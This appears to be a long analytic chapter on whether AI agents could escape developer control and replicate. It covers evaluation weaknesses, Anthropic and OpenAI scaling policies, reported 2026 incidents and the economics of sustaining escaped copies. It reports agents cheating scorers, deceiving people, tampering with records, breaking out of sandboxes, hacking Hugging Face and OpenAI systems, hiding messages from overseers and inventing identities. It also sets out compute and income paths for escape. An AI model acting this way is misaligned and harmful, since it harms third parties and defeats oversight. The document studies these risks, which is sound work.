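Simulated services usually make a test too easy. A mock payment company has no fraud department, and a simulated cloud provider does not close suspicious accounts. Evaluators also tend to give agents things that an uncontrolled AI would have to obtain itself. In the 2023 pilot, agents received account credentials for most tasks because they often failed to open accounts themselves. The institute warns in its trends report that success on its simplified tasks doesn't guarantee success at the real equivalents.

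Other errors make models look weaker than they are. Elicitation is the work of getting a model's best performance out of it, and doing it poorly can lower a score a great deal. The trends report says that in late 2024 the best outside harnesses raised the average success rate on SWE-bench, a set of software problems, by almost 40% over a basic harness. Retraining can also raise scores. Kinniment and colleagues found that the released version of GPT-4 completed three more of their tasks than an earlier version, after OpenAI had trained it to be more helpful and less harmful without trying to make it better at replicating.

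Developers' own tests can underestimate what a model can do. Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing before answering or taking the best of several attempts. It thought the risk that it had seriously underestimated its models was low. That may be right, but a company that uses a model's failure on tests as evidence of safety has a particular duty to get the model's best performance on them.

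A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. During RepliBench, some models noticed that their surroundings were simulated and then refused to finish the task. Others claimed to have done work they had not done, or skipped parts that seemed ethically dubious. Such behaviour lowers the score without revealing much about ability. A more worrying possibility is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms to hide what it can do. The institute searched over 2,700 transcripts of earlier tests and found no written reasoning about sandbagging, though in a few cases models noticed the evaluation and acted differently. This search would miss a model that did not write its reasons down. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* still lists among its limitations the possibility that awareness of evaluations is more common than the company believes.

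### Running out of hard tasks

METR's time horizon tries to measure general autonomy with a single number. Evaluators estimate how long each task in a suite takes a skilled human, record how often the model succeeds, and fit a curve on which success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. In its simplest form,

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ),

where t is the human time for the task, h is the model's horizon and b sets how steeply success falls. When t equals h, the chance is one half. A horizon of two hours therefore means that the model completes about half of the tasks that take a person two hours. It does not mean that the model runs for two hours, or that it can be trusted with two-hour jobs. A chain of six tasks at exactly the horizon would succeed less than 2% of the time.

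The institute applied the same method to its cyber tasks and found that the horizon rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025, doubling roughly every eight months. METR, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but said that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Locating the point where a model fails half the time requires enough tasks that it fails. If a model passes nearly every task, the suite can give only a lower bound on its horizon.

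Karnofsky (2024) pointed out in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* that most evaluations of dangerous abilities are much easier than causing the harm they are meant to warn about. Such tests are useful as long as models fail them, because a model that can't answer questions about a weapon can't guide someone through making it. When models start to pass, the tests can no longer rule out the danger, but passing doesn't show that the danger is real.

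Karnofsky proposes the limit eval, the hardest test of an ability that someone could in principle run and use for a decision. To test whether an AI system could help someone build a weapon, for example, the eval might have it guide an amateur through a harmless project of similar difficulty. Developers can start with tests that are easier to run and that a model would have to pass before it could pass the limit eval. A model that passes the limit eval might still lack the dangerous ability, but there would be no practical way left to check, so Karnofsky thinks developers should then act as though it may well have the ability.

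Karnofsky does not give a limit eval for replication. A reasonable one would start an agent in a realistic but closed network with a copy of its weights and no money, and require it to support a growing number of copies for weeks while a competent team tried to remove them. This would be expensive, mostly because the simulated outside world would have to be convincing. But it would test the ability people are worried about, which a task involving a Bitcoin wallet does not.

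### How companies moved the line

A threshold affects what a company does only if the company attaches a consequence to it. Karnofsky calls a capability with such a consequence a tripwire. The company makes an if-then commitment to have certain protections in place if a model has a certain ability, and to delay the model if necessary.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of September 2023 was an early example. It grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels and required the third level, ASL-3, for a model with various precursors of autonomous replication. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company also committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level.

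In practice Anthropic watched for an easier warning sign, which it called the "yellow line". The discussion of *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the rule from one of the company's evaluation reports. A model reached the line if it scored at least 50% on five tasks that would each take a human expert two to eight hours, which meant passing three of them. It passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts (pass@10 again). A model that succeeded on one attempt in fifteen at every task would have had about an even chance of reaching the line. A low bar is reasonable for an alarm, which should go off early, but it also makes it tempting to decide afterwards that crossing it means little.

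The second version of the policy, in October 2024, turned the replication threshold into a checkpoint that would lead to closer assessment but would not automatically require the stronger safeguards. A critic in the discussion of *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, also on LessWrong, objected that the company had not explained the change and called the new policy "almost maximally flexible". The critic also argued that Anthropic should have been able to make clearer commitments after a year of experience. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* adds that the new text said nothing about self-exfiltration, and that its protections for weights had changed from "containment", which covers a model trying to get out, to "security", which is mainly about people trying to get in.

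Some of this criticism may go too far. One participant in the discussion of the yellow line concluded that Anthropic had not clearly changed its policy, because it had never equated the five tasks with the official threshold. If so, the company may just have chosen a poor warning sign. Anthropic said that it had replaced some placeholder autonomy tasks with better ones, and that the old policy was ambiguous about whether this required an amendment. Still, outsiders could not easily tell whether a model had stayed below the line or the line had moved, which a public threshold is supposed to make clear.

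Version 3.0, in February 2026, dropped the replication checkpoint as part of a general rewrite. Anthropic's (2026) reasons concerned thresholds in general. Preset capability levels had proved much more ambiguous than the company expected, and the science of evaluation was too weak to settle whether a model had passed one. For example, its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies took so long that stronger models were available before the studies finished. Anthropic had met the ASL-3 requirements at reasonable cost, but it thought that a single company might be unable to put the protections for higher levels in place without help from governments, which had been slow to act.

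The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It relies more on published risk reports, in which the company argues claim by claim that its models are acceptably safe. These reports can cover how abilities, motives and safeguards interact, while a threshold covers only one ability at a time. The August 2026 report, for instance, has separate arguments about reversible and irreversible threats from models used inside the company. But readers must now judge a long argument written by the party with the most to lose from an unfavourable answer, and the policy requires outside review only in certain circumstances.

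OpenAI made a similar change earlier. Its first *Preparedness Framework*, from 2023, covered replication under a tracked category called model autonomy. The 2025 version moved autonomous replication and adaptation to a research category, for abilities that might contribute to severe harm but do not yet meet the company's criteria for close tracking. Those criteria require the risk to be plausible, measurable, severe and new compared with existing risks, and the harm to be instantaneous or irremediable. Research categories receive further study but have no level at which OpenAI must add safeguards.

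Karnofsky's criteria for a good tripwire overlap with these. His criteria are a plausible route to harm, protections difficult enough to need advance planning, very high potential damage, a description clear enough to guide a limit eval, and some chance that the ability will arrive fairly soon. He defines very high damage as a real possibility of a catastrophe costing over $100 billion, or a substantial likelihood of one costing over $10 billion. His six proposed tripwires cover chemical and biological weapons, cyber operations, persuasion and automated AI research, but none covers replication. Karnofsky disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

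Replication does fairly well on most of Karnofsky's criteria. Securing weights is hard, test scores have risen quickly, and a limit eval is at least imaginable. The damage criterion is harder to meet, because copies can spread without hurting anyone. Karnofsky also leaves out some abilities because another tripwire would give adequate warning. A strong cyber threshold might give that warning for replication, since a model that could keep its copies running against determined defenders would probably also be a formidable hacker.

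Kinniment and colleagues made the opposing argument in 2023. They wrote that once a system can replicate, it becomes much harder to set an upper limit on what else it might do, because evaluators have to consider years of running time and thousands or millions of copies. The copies could pay for their own improvement, or do great harm through ordinary fraud and blackmail on a large scale. This seems a good reason to keep replication as a threshold, even if it is a poor measure of immediate damage. It would give some indication of whether people could still stop a system afterwards, whereas other thresholds measure how much harm the system can do. A system may well cross a cyber threshold first, but a company would still want to know when people could no longer stop it.

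### Changes since the 2026 incidents

*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the last edition of Anthropic's policy before the July incidents, took effect three days before OpenAI's agents began breaking into Hugging Face. Anthropic's main response, at the end of August, was to change how it runs tests. CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents* reports that the company had paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models for several weeks and had since built a classifier that detects an agent trying to escape a test, blocks the action and alerts a human. According to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*, outside testers must now use hardened environments without internet access, monitor the model continuously, and check whether the task they have set is impossible.

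In November, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish news article, cited a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of its policy. The article links the news to criticism of the race towards AI that can build itself, which suggests that automated research was the trigger and that replication had little to do with it. OpenAI has promised to rewrite its own framework, which could change how it treats replication.

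The new testing rules are reasonable, since agents had attacked real companies from inside evaluations, but they make realistic replication tests more difficult. An agent without internet access cannot show whether it could rent a server from a real provider or whether the provider would notice. Evaluators will have to build better simulations of providers and their monitoring, or accept less certain answers.

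## Getting free of the developer

An agent built on a closed model depends on its developer's chips for every step. To stay uncontrolled for longer than it takes someone to notice, it has to end that dependence or hide it. It therefore crosses the threshold when it can keep running somewhere the developer cannot shut it down.

### Four events that people call escape

Journalists and researchers used the word "escape" for much of what AI agents did in the summer of 2026. The title of the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, for example, refers to agents that got out of a test environment. In October 2026 the AI researcher Oliver Sourbut more usefully distinguished between breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration.

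| Event | What the instance does | Where it runs afterwards | Can the developer end it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking out | Gets past the limits of its test environment, for example onto the open internet | The developer's machines | Yes |
| Breaking in | Enters a computer system that belongs to someone else | The developer's machines | Yes |
| Insider infiltration | Takes hold of the developer's own systems from inside | The developer's machines, perhaps without any record | Yes, if the developer finds it |
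| Full escape | Runs on machines outside the developer's control | Elsewhere | No |

Test environments of this kind are called sandboxes. An agent that leaves its sandbox can send commands to a computer on another continent, but the model that writes those commands still runs on the developer's chips, so the commands stop when the developer switches those chips off. Any small programs the agent has left running on other machines can still do damage, but without a connection to the model they have none of its abilities.

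To escape fully, an AI needs a copy of its weights and enough chips elsewhere to run them. Copying weights past realistic defences was one of the RepliBench tasks that were difficult for models in 2025. An agent running on an open-weight model doesn't need to steal weights, because they are already public, and only the person running it has to lose control of it.

An agent could also get partly free of the developer by running its harness on a rented server and sending requests through an account that looks like any other customer's. The developer could refuse those requests, but would first have to find them among billions. Insider infiltration presents the same difficulty, because even a working off switch is useful only if somebody knows there is a reason to use it.

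### What METR found inside four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) provides the most direct evidence on infiltration. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and the models' unedited written reasoning, along with private information about how the companies used and monitored them. METR then assessed whether agents inside the companies could start a rogue deployment, meaning a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission, and how well that deployment would withstand attempts to find and remove it.

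METR's *Progress Report* (2026) sorts the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. METR found that agents could finish some software projects that take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent. On hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or overstepped limits to finish, or to look as if they had finished. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken an egregious step to gain lasting power.

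A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. But the researcher could plan in private, an advantage that the models METR studied lacked because they had to do their hardest reasoning in text, which monitors can read. METR judged that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes.

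METR concluded that agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment but could not have made it highly robust. The agents could not have hidden a large one from an active company investigation, or kept one running through a high-priority effort to shut it down. Both findings depend on the company already suspecting something and treating it as urgent. METR also expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

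METR openly acknowledged the arrangement's weaknesses. Any company could have withdrawn silently before approving the release of its private information. Companies could also remove or anonymise that information, and METR flagged this only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR left out some unflattering claims that were neither well supported nor central, in part because it depends on good relations with the companies. However, no company had the right to approve the final text, an improvement on some earlier arrangements. The date may be the more serious limit, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face four months later ran on newer models.

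### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was running a cyber evaluation called ExploitGym, in which each agent had to break into a target program through one specified flaw. The agents worked in sandboxes without direct internet access. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the most the models could do.

Many of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI found afterwards that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%). Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an improvised message board, so an unsolved task was nearly fifty times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

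Similar behaviour had begun in May, during training. Agents that could not get a file left notes for other agents in a shared service that supplied software packages. By 26 May some had used a flaw in that service to reach the internet, and an internal team saw part of this around the same time. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym, but the on-call team advised that the run did not need to stop. When the service failed on 4 July, responders discovered that agents had administrator access to it. They took it offline, closed the flaw and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day, and they soon got past the repaired controls through a different, previously unknown flaw.

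METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what happened next. It is based on six days of research at OpenAI by two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and about 1,200 of them used a new message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

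The agents had found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online. On 11 July they used these and flaws in the company's software to start running commands on its systems. In under 13 hours they went from one compromised process to administrator access across several groups of machines. They also downloaded four private code repositories and obtained credentials and some internal data. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events.

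The attack lasted about two and a half days. Activity against Hugging Face dropped sharply early on 12 July, when a large share of OpenAI's agent runs ended at the same moment, for reasons that METR could not establish. Hugging Face did not cut off the remaining access until 13 July.

OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to the tasks, while METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. Within hours the agents had found a way to generate the answers, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. OpenAI had set up no such check, so the agents could have passed with the answers they already had.

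METR's version fits the messages better, but METR had to rely on AI agents to read most of the transcripts. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, and METR could not rule out that they had misled it. On either account, the agents under investigation were trying to pass a test, and leaving OpenAI's machines for good would not have helped them.

Hugging Face noticed the attack first and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to find out whether the breach had affected its own data. On 19 July, OpenAI received an alert about separate activity on its own systems. It did not conclude that its agents were probably the attackers until 20 July, when the two companies compared stolen credentials.

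### Inside OpenAI's own systems

The activity behind that alert came closer to insider infiltration. Agents from a different internal model had found key material that earlier agents had left in the shared service. They used it to regain administrator access and then took administrator control of a group of machines in OpenAI's research environment. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told an audience in November that agents had taken over "a big chunk" of OpenAI's computing infrastructure, according to the Hindustan Times. OpenAI's account supports this for part of the research environment, but the company regained control quickly. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and shut down six of the agents' workloads.

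By 23 July OpenAI had reported that it had shut down all work with that family of research models, and it had locked away the weights. On 29 July it found one more version still in use. OpenAI had set up that version itself, so it was not a rogue copy, but finding it still took ten days from the first alert. A company that can overlook one of its own deployments for that long could presumably overlook one that an agent had started and tried to hide.

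In Sourbut's terms, the agents broke out of their sandboxes, broke into Hugging Face and infiltrated part of OpenAI. They did not fully escape. They took credentials, data and code from Hugging Face, none of which would let them run their model elsewhere. OpenAI moved the research model's weights to restricted storage and began changing the keys that protect them. This is a sensible precaution when intruders have held administrator access, and it does not imply that anyone had copied the weights.

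The episode was also not quite a rogue deployment in METR's sense, because OpenAI had started the runs and knew they were going, though it did not know what the agents were doing. METR's conclusion from the spring held up in one respect, since a high-priority effort did stop the agents. But OpenAI had investigated twice before, on 27 June and 5 July, and both times the activity resumed or continued. The agents were not very stealthy, but poor stealth only protects a developer if somebody is looking. They wrote their messages into the names of folders in a service that OpenAI hosted, and they tampered with records to fool an automated scorer, apparently without much thought of human investigators.

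### What seven hundred agents reveal about one

A group of agents carried out the break-in, so it is not direct evidence of what a lone instance could do. However, OpenAI attributes the main chain of compromises at Hugging Face to one instance of the research model. In METR's account, one agent found working credentials and the first way of extracting data, but a second agent was the first to run commands on Hugging Face's servers. Both accounts suggest that a few agents did the decisive hacking while hundreds repeated or extended it.

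METR also writes that the group reached milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. But those milestones belonged mostly to the projects for cheating the scorer. In some experiments, an agent submitted its task and left behind a program that reported on the scorer after the agent had stopped running. In others, an agent risked its own task to produce information for the rest. A lone agent cannot learn this way because it has nobody to report to after its run ends, though it could still have found a flaw in a website. METR adds that it's hard to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

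Having more agents also makes it more likely that at least one finds a way in, just as a larger fleet makes at least one failure more likely. If each agent had a one-in-a-thousand chance (an invented figure) of finding a particular way in, at least one of 1,200 independent agents would find it about 70% of the time. Once that agent posts its discovery, the rest can use it. Its success wouldn't show that any instance could have done the same, because it was the lucky one among 1,200.

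An instance that could start its own sub-agents would not need an existing group. It could run the same larger search and sacrifice some of the sub-agents, and their work would count as its own. But it would lack the computing power to run hundreds of instances for days, which OpenAI supplied to the July agents.

### One agent on the open internet

Tests at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) come closer to the case of a single instance. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cyber challenge with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 did so in 9 of its 43 runs (about 21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35 (about 3%). AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 by Sol. The sample is small and AISI set permissive conditions, so these are not estimates of how the models behave in ordinary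 use.

Most of the 19 actions came from one Mythos 5 agent. It invented identities to get malicious code into a public software project. It also tried to get real people, or their AI coding tools, to run files it sent them. When someone challenged its code in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The agent didn't need a group to sustain this deception, though later agents did find and reuse accounts that an earlier one had left behind. The attack failed because people were careful, but AISI says the margin was narrow in several cases.

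AISI stresses that no agent broke out of a sandbox. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and no agent attacked its internal systems. In some runs, a mistake in the task prompt suggested that the challenge had no legitimate solution, but agents also misbehaved in some runs where it clearly had one. AISI could not establish when the agents understood that their targets were real.

Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July and September, all from evaluations that had internet access by mistake. In one, Opus 4.7 attacked a real business with a name like its target's. The Hindustan Times also lists an internal research model that compromised unrelated accounts before it backed off, and a Mythos 5 agent that published a malicious software package, which real systems then installed.

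The fourth incident is the most instructive about control. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*, it happened in January, when a Claude Opus 4.6 agent accidentally made its target unreachable, making its task impossible. The agent tried to abort, but a fault in the harness prevented it. It then attacked a third party's machine, found a password, gained administrator access and kept collecting credentials until it used up its token budget (the amount of text it was allowed to process), a limit that had nothing to do with the attack. Nobody noticed until August, about seven months later, when Anthropic identified the transcripts. An AI-assisted search of 141,000 others had missed them.

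Later disclosures were mostly less serious. On the day AISI published its findings, OpenAI reported another case of its models hacking companies, according to Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us*. ITPro, citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI's agents had also left messages for one another on ten further websites, including a high-school teacher's chemistry site. The messages were closer to spam than to hacking. OpenAI said it had found nothing else on the scale of the Hugging Face incident.

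On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient but never ran them, the Hindustan Times reports. OpenAI suspected the behaviour was a side effect of training models to resist malicious instructions hidden in text, but was not sure. None of these cases involved an instance that kept running after its operators shut it down.

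### Missing precautions and real ability

Several security specialists thought the talk of rogue AI was overblown. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, told Scientific American that the OpenAI agent had been given a task and had cheated. *‘Going rogue’* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes the neuroscientist Anil Seth as saying that the agents in the Anthropic incidents were doing exactly what humans had told them to do.

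Seth's description fits an agent that mistakes a real business for a fictional target, but not the agents at OpenAI. They were instructed to use only the specified flaw, and METR found that they recognised the attack on Hugging Face as out of scope and joined in anyway. Cheating on a test is a more ordinary motive than wanting freedom, but that may not reassure the people whose systems an agent has entered.

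The practitioners have a stronger case on containment. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* calls the sandbox breach a classic containment failure, and OpenAI's own account supports this. Many agents shared one set of credentials for the package service, and on 19 July agents exploited a publicly known flaw in the underlying machine's operating system. OpenAI had also left out controls that it uses in its products. In preliminary experiments after the break-in, the automated reviewer from its coding product would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the transcripts it checked. With the product's harness and instructions, the models' tendency to attack systems outside the task could fall to less than 1% of the earlier rate. OpenAI has an interest in showing that its products are safer than its laboratory, and it already knew what to look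 for when it ran these tests. The results still suggest that ordinary precautions would have made the episode much less likely.

Timely patching and further layers of defence would not have made the agents less capable. Patching could not have closed some of the flaws the agents used, because nobody knew about them, but further layers of defence might have contained the damage. A security expert quoted in Loughborough University's *AI models ‘escaping’ test lab isn’t evidence of rogue AI* blames inadequate containment, but says professionals should take seriously the models' ability to chain several flaws together and sustain a complex operation. SANS likewise considers the new development to be that an agent completed the whole sequence unsupervised.

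OpenAI's figures imply that models had solved 700 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks at least once, though over many attempts. This seems to weaken the case of SANS, which is somewhat reassured by benchmarks on which the strongest models solved only 10–20% of the tasks. Haggstrom, in *Going rogue*, calls the break-in the clearest warning shot so far.

The containment a model needs also depends on how capable it is. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and admits that it did not revisit the decision quickly enough as the models improved. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, as was standard in its cyber tests. These conditions had seemed safe enough for earlier models but were not safe enough for Mythos 5.

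## Getting money and computing power

The agents that broke into Hugging Face never had to pay for anything, because OpenAI supplied their processors and electricity. An instance that escaped fully would lose that support. It would need power, a network connection, any accounts the suppliers require, and enough graphics processors, the chips that run most AI models, to hold its weights. It could pay for these with money it had earned or stolen, or use someone else's machines without permission.

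### What the hardware costs

For a model to run at a useful speed, its weights must fit in the processors' memory. Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre processor, has 80 gigabytes of memory. An open-weight model with 32 billion weights of one byte each takes about 32 gigabytes, so it fits on one H100 with room for the text it is working on. Storing each weight in half a byte reduces accuracy somewhat, but the model then fits on a good gaming graphics card.

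Developers of the leading closed models rarely publish their sizes, so the hardware needs of those models are guesswork. A model with 10 trillion weights would take up 5 terabytes at half a byte per weight, or 10 terabytes at one byte. A standard server holds eight H100 processors with 640 gigabytes of memory in total. Informal estimates are 8 to 12 servers for the smaller file and about 20 for the larger one, including some working memory. The number could be several times lower if the model is smaller than assumed, and newer processors with more memory would also reduce it.

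The table uses an assumed rent of $2.50 an hour for each processor. This is a reasonable round figure for an H100, though prices vary by provider and by month.

| Model | Memory for the weights | H100 processors | Rent per hour | Rent for 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 billion weights, one byte each | 32 GB | 1 | $2.50 | $1,800 |
| 1 trillion weights, half a byte each | 500 GB | 8 | $20 | $14,400 |
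| 10 trillion weights, half a byte each | 5 TB | 64–96 | $160–240 | $115,200–172,800 |
| 10 trillion weights, one byte each | 10 TB | 160 | $400 | $288,000 |

The 20 servers in the bottom row need to be connected, but perhaps not by a very special link. Each server can hold one part of the model and pass a small intermediate result to the next. If that result is 32 kilobytes for each token (a word or part of a word), a link carrying one gigabyte a second could handle about 30,000 tokens a second across all the model's conversations, though each conversation would be rather slow. By the same informal estimates, this speed is borderline, and a less reliable link would leave the processors idle much of the time.

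Server rent normally includes electricity. An eight-processor server draws about 10 kilowatts, which costs around a dollar an hour at ten cents per kilowatt-hour, or a twentieth of the rent. Several homes together use that much power, so someone might notice if the server were running unannounced in an ordinary office.

### When income covers the rent

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, describe AI systems that could pay for their own operation. They define a self-sovereign agent as a lasting AI system that obtains and spends its own resources, acts through digital services, and needs no continuing human participation. Such an agent becomes self-funding when, over some period,

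expected income ≥ model use + tools + servers + transaction fees + failed attempts.

For an instance that rents its own processors, model use and servers are mostly the same cost. If its other costs are small, it only has to earn more per hour than it pays in rent. An instance on eight processors has to earn more than $20 an hour, day and night, or $14,400 every 30 days.

Suppose it earns $30 an hour. The surplus is $10 an hour, or $7,200 in 30 days, which would pay for half a month of a second server. If the second copy earned nothing, the first would need $40 an hour to support both. But if the second copy can also earn $30 an hour, it only needs enough money to get started, and

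time to fund the next copy = start-up money / (income per hour − rent per hour).

This takes 60 days if the start-up money is a month's rent, and two days if it is one day's rent ($480). In the second case the population would double every two days, but that couldn't last, because the copies would soon be competing for the same customers. Still, a modest surplus could pay for rapid growth, provided that work is plentiful and new copies start earning quickly.

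An instance with savings can also survive for a long time while losing money. If it earned $15 an hour, $5 less than it cost to run, $14,400 in stolen money would keep it running for 120 days. In reply to the objection that self-sufficiency is too difficult, Qu and colleagues similarly argue that an agent need only be profitable in a narrow line of work, or some of the time.

Somebody builds their agents to be independent and may supply the first wallet and server, while an escaped instance would have to find its own start-up money. This difference shrinks once a builder loses interest in an agent or control of it.

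### Earning it

Early attempts to have a model run a business went poorly. In Project Vend, a 2025 experiment by Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month and lost money. It found suppliers and took orders, but it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid and let staff talk it into discounts. Andon Labs' Vending-Bench is a simulation in which a model starts with $500 and manages a vending machine. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 finished the second version, which covers a simulated year, with about $8,000. That is a good return on $500, but it is less than a dollar an hour, and a single vending machine limits how much a model can earn.

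Freelance work has no such limit. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) tests AI agents on 240 projects that human professionals had already completed, most of them through the freelance platform Upwork, in fields including animation, architecture, audio and data analysis. The median cost was $200 and the median time was 11.5 hours, while the averages were $633 and 28.9 hours. An agent receives the client's brief and files and produces the finished work. Human evaluators then compare it with the professional's version and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

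| Date | Best model | Projects at professional standard |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The July score comes from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* and the November one from a Dutch news article, Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026). Part of the July increase came from a better set-up, in which a second agent criticised the work and the first revised it. The next-best model in November, Opus 5.5, scored only 21.3%, so the record is weak evidence of what most models could earn.

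An instance would have to earn $480 a day to pay for eight processors. With a 41.3% acceptance rate, that would take about two attempts a day at the average price of $633, or about six at the median price. That pace seems feasible, because one server can work on several projects at once. But Fable 5.2 is a closed model, so an instance of it could do this work on a rented server only if it had stolen the weights, and running them might well take far more than eight processors.

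An agent would also have to find customers, whereas the index gives it projects. The freelancers whom Mazeika and colleagues recruited had completed 89 earlier jobs on average, and a new account would have no record. An account that disappointed nearly six clients in ten would probably not get many more. The agent may also not know which finished work to withhold. The Center for AI Safety found that agents were too optimistic about their own work, and that an automated judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects when human judges accepted 6.3%.

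The benchmark also leaves out projects that require talking to the client. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviews it along with two similar tests and concludes that the tasks are too self-contained for high scores to imply that AI can do a whole job. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on actual tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI and found that none met Epoch's standard for an employee. An escaped instance would not need to meet that standard, but it would need to get paid for its work.

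Running costs could exceed what an AI earns from these projects. In July the evaluators allowed Fable 5 up to $150 of model use per project. If the projects it completed were typical in price, its average return was 15.8% of $633, or $100, so a project that used the full allowance would have lost money. The same calculation with Fable 5.2's score gives $261 at the average price but only $83 at the median. Its profitability therefore depends on whether it can do the expensive projects or mostly the cheap ones. Qu and colleagues complain that benchmarks seldom measure income and running costs together.

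Freelance rates may also fall. In a survey reported in PYMNTS's *The Wage to Wallet™ Index*, 28.7% of digital freelancers said that clients had asked them to lower their rates because AI could do the work more cheaply. An escaped instance would compete with legitimate AI services that buy processors in bulk and don't have to hide. Model improvements that make the instance better at freelance work are also likely to lower the pay for that work.

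Other ways of earning currently look worse than freelancing. Qu and colleagues cite a builder's claim that his agent published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or $1.19 an hour. That would cover the roughly $1 an hour that the Chinese company MiniMax advertises as the cost of running one of its models, but not the rent on a single H100. They also mention Truth Terminal, a chatbot with its own social-media account and cryptocurrency wallet. They say most such agents depend on issuing novelty coins, so a change in one platform's rules could end their income.

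One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* describes a more ambitious attempt. The newsletter's writer asked the model to launch a business that would make at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. Fable 5.2 considered 22 ideas and chose a service that tells equipment sellers about upcoming park and water projects. It then read the public agendas of 201 local governments to produce the first issues, and wrote a marketing plan. This is impressive work, but it isn't income yet. Even if the business met its target, $20,000 a year is $2.28 an hour around the clock, slightly less than the rent on one H100.

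### Stealing it

An AI that steals money doesn't need satisfied customers. Late in 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues tested how much AI agents could steal from smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency without a person approving each payment. They worked with Anthropic's fellows programme and ran the tests on copies of public blockchains (the shared ledgers that record cryptocurrency payments), so no real money moved.

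In the first test, ten models tried to rob 405 smart contracts that real attackers had robbed between 2020 and 2025. With up to eight attempts each, the models together succeeded on 207, and the simulated thefts came to $550.1 million. Some models' training data could have included accounts of the original attacks, so the results are more useful for contracts robbed after the models' training data ended. On those, three models took up to $4.6 million in total. The best, Claude Opus 4.5, succeeded on 13 of 20 and took $3.7 million, enough to rent an eight-processor server for about 21 years.

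These sums depend heavily on luck. Two flaws accounted for 92% of the $4.6 million, leaving an average of about $22,000 for each of the other 17 contracts. Xiao and colleagues also report that the takings doubled every 1.3 months over the previous year, but when one or two targets dominate the total, growth in dollars is weak evidence of growth in ability. These contracts were also already known to have flaws, whereas an agent without that knowledge would have to search through many sound ones.

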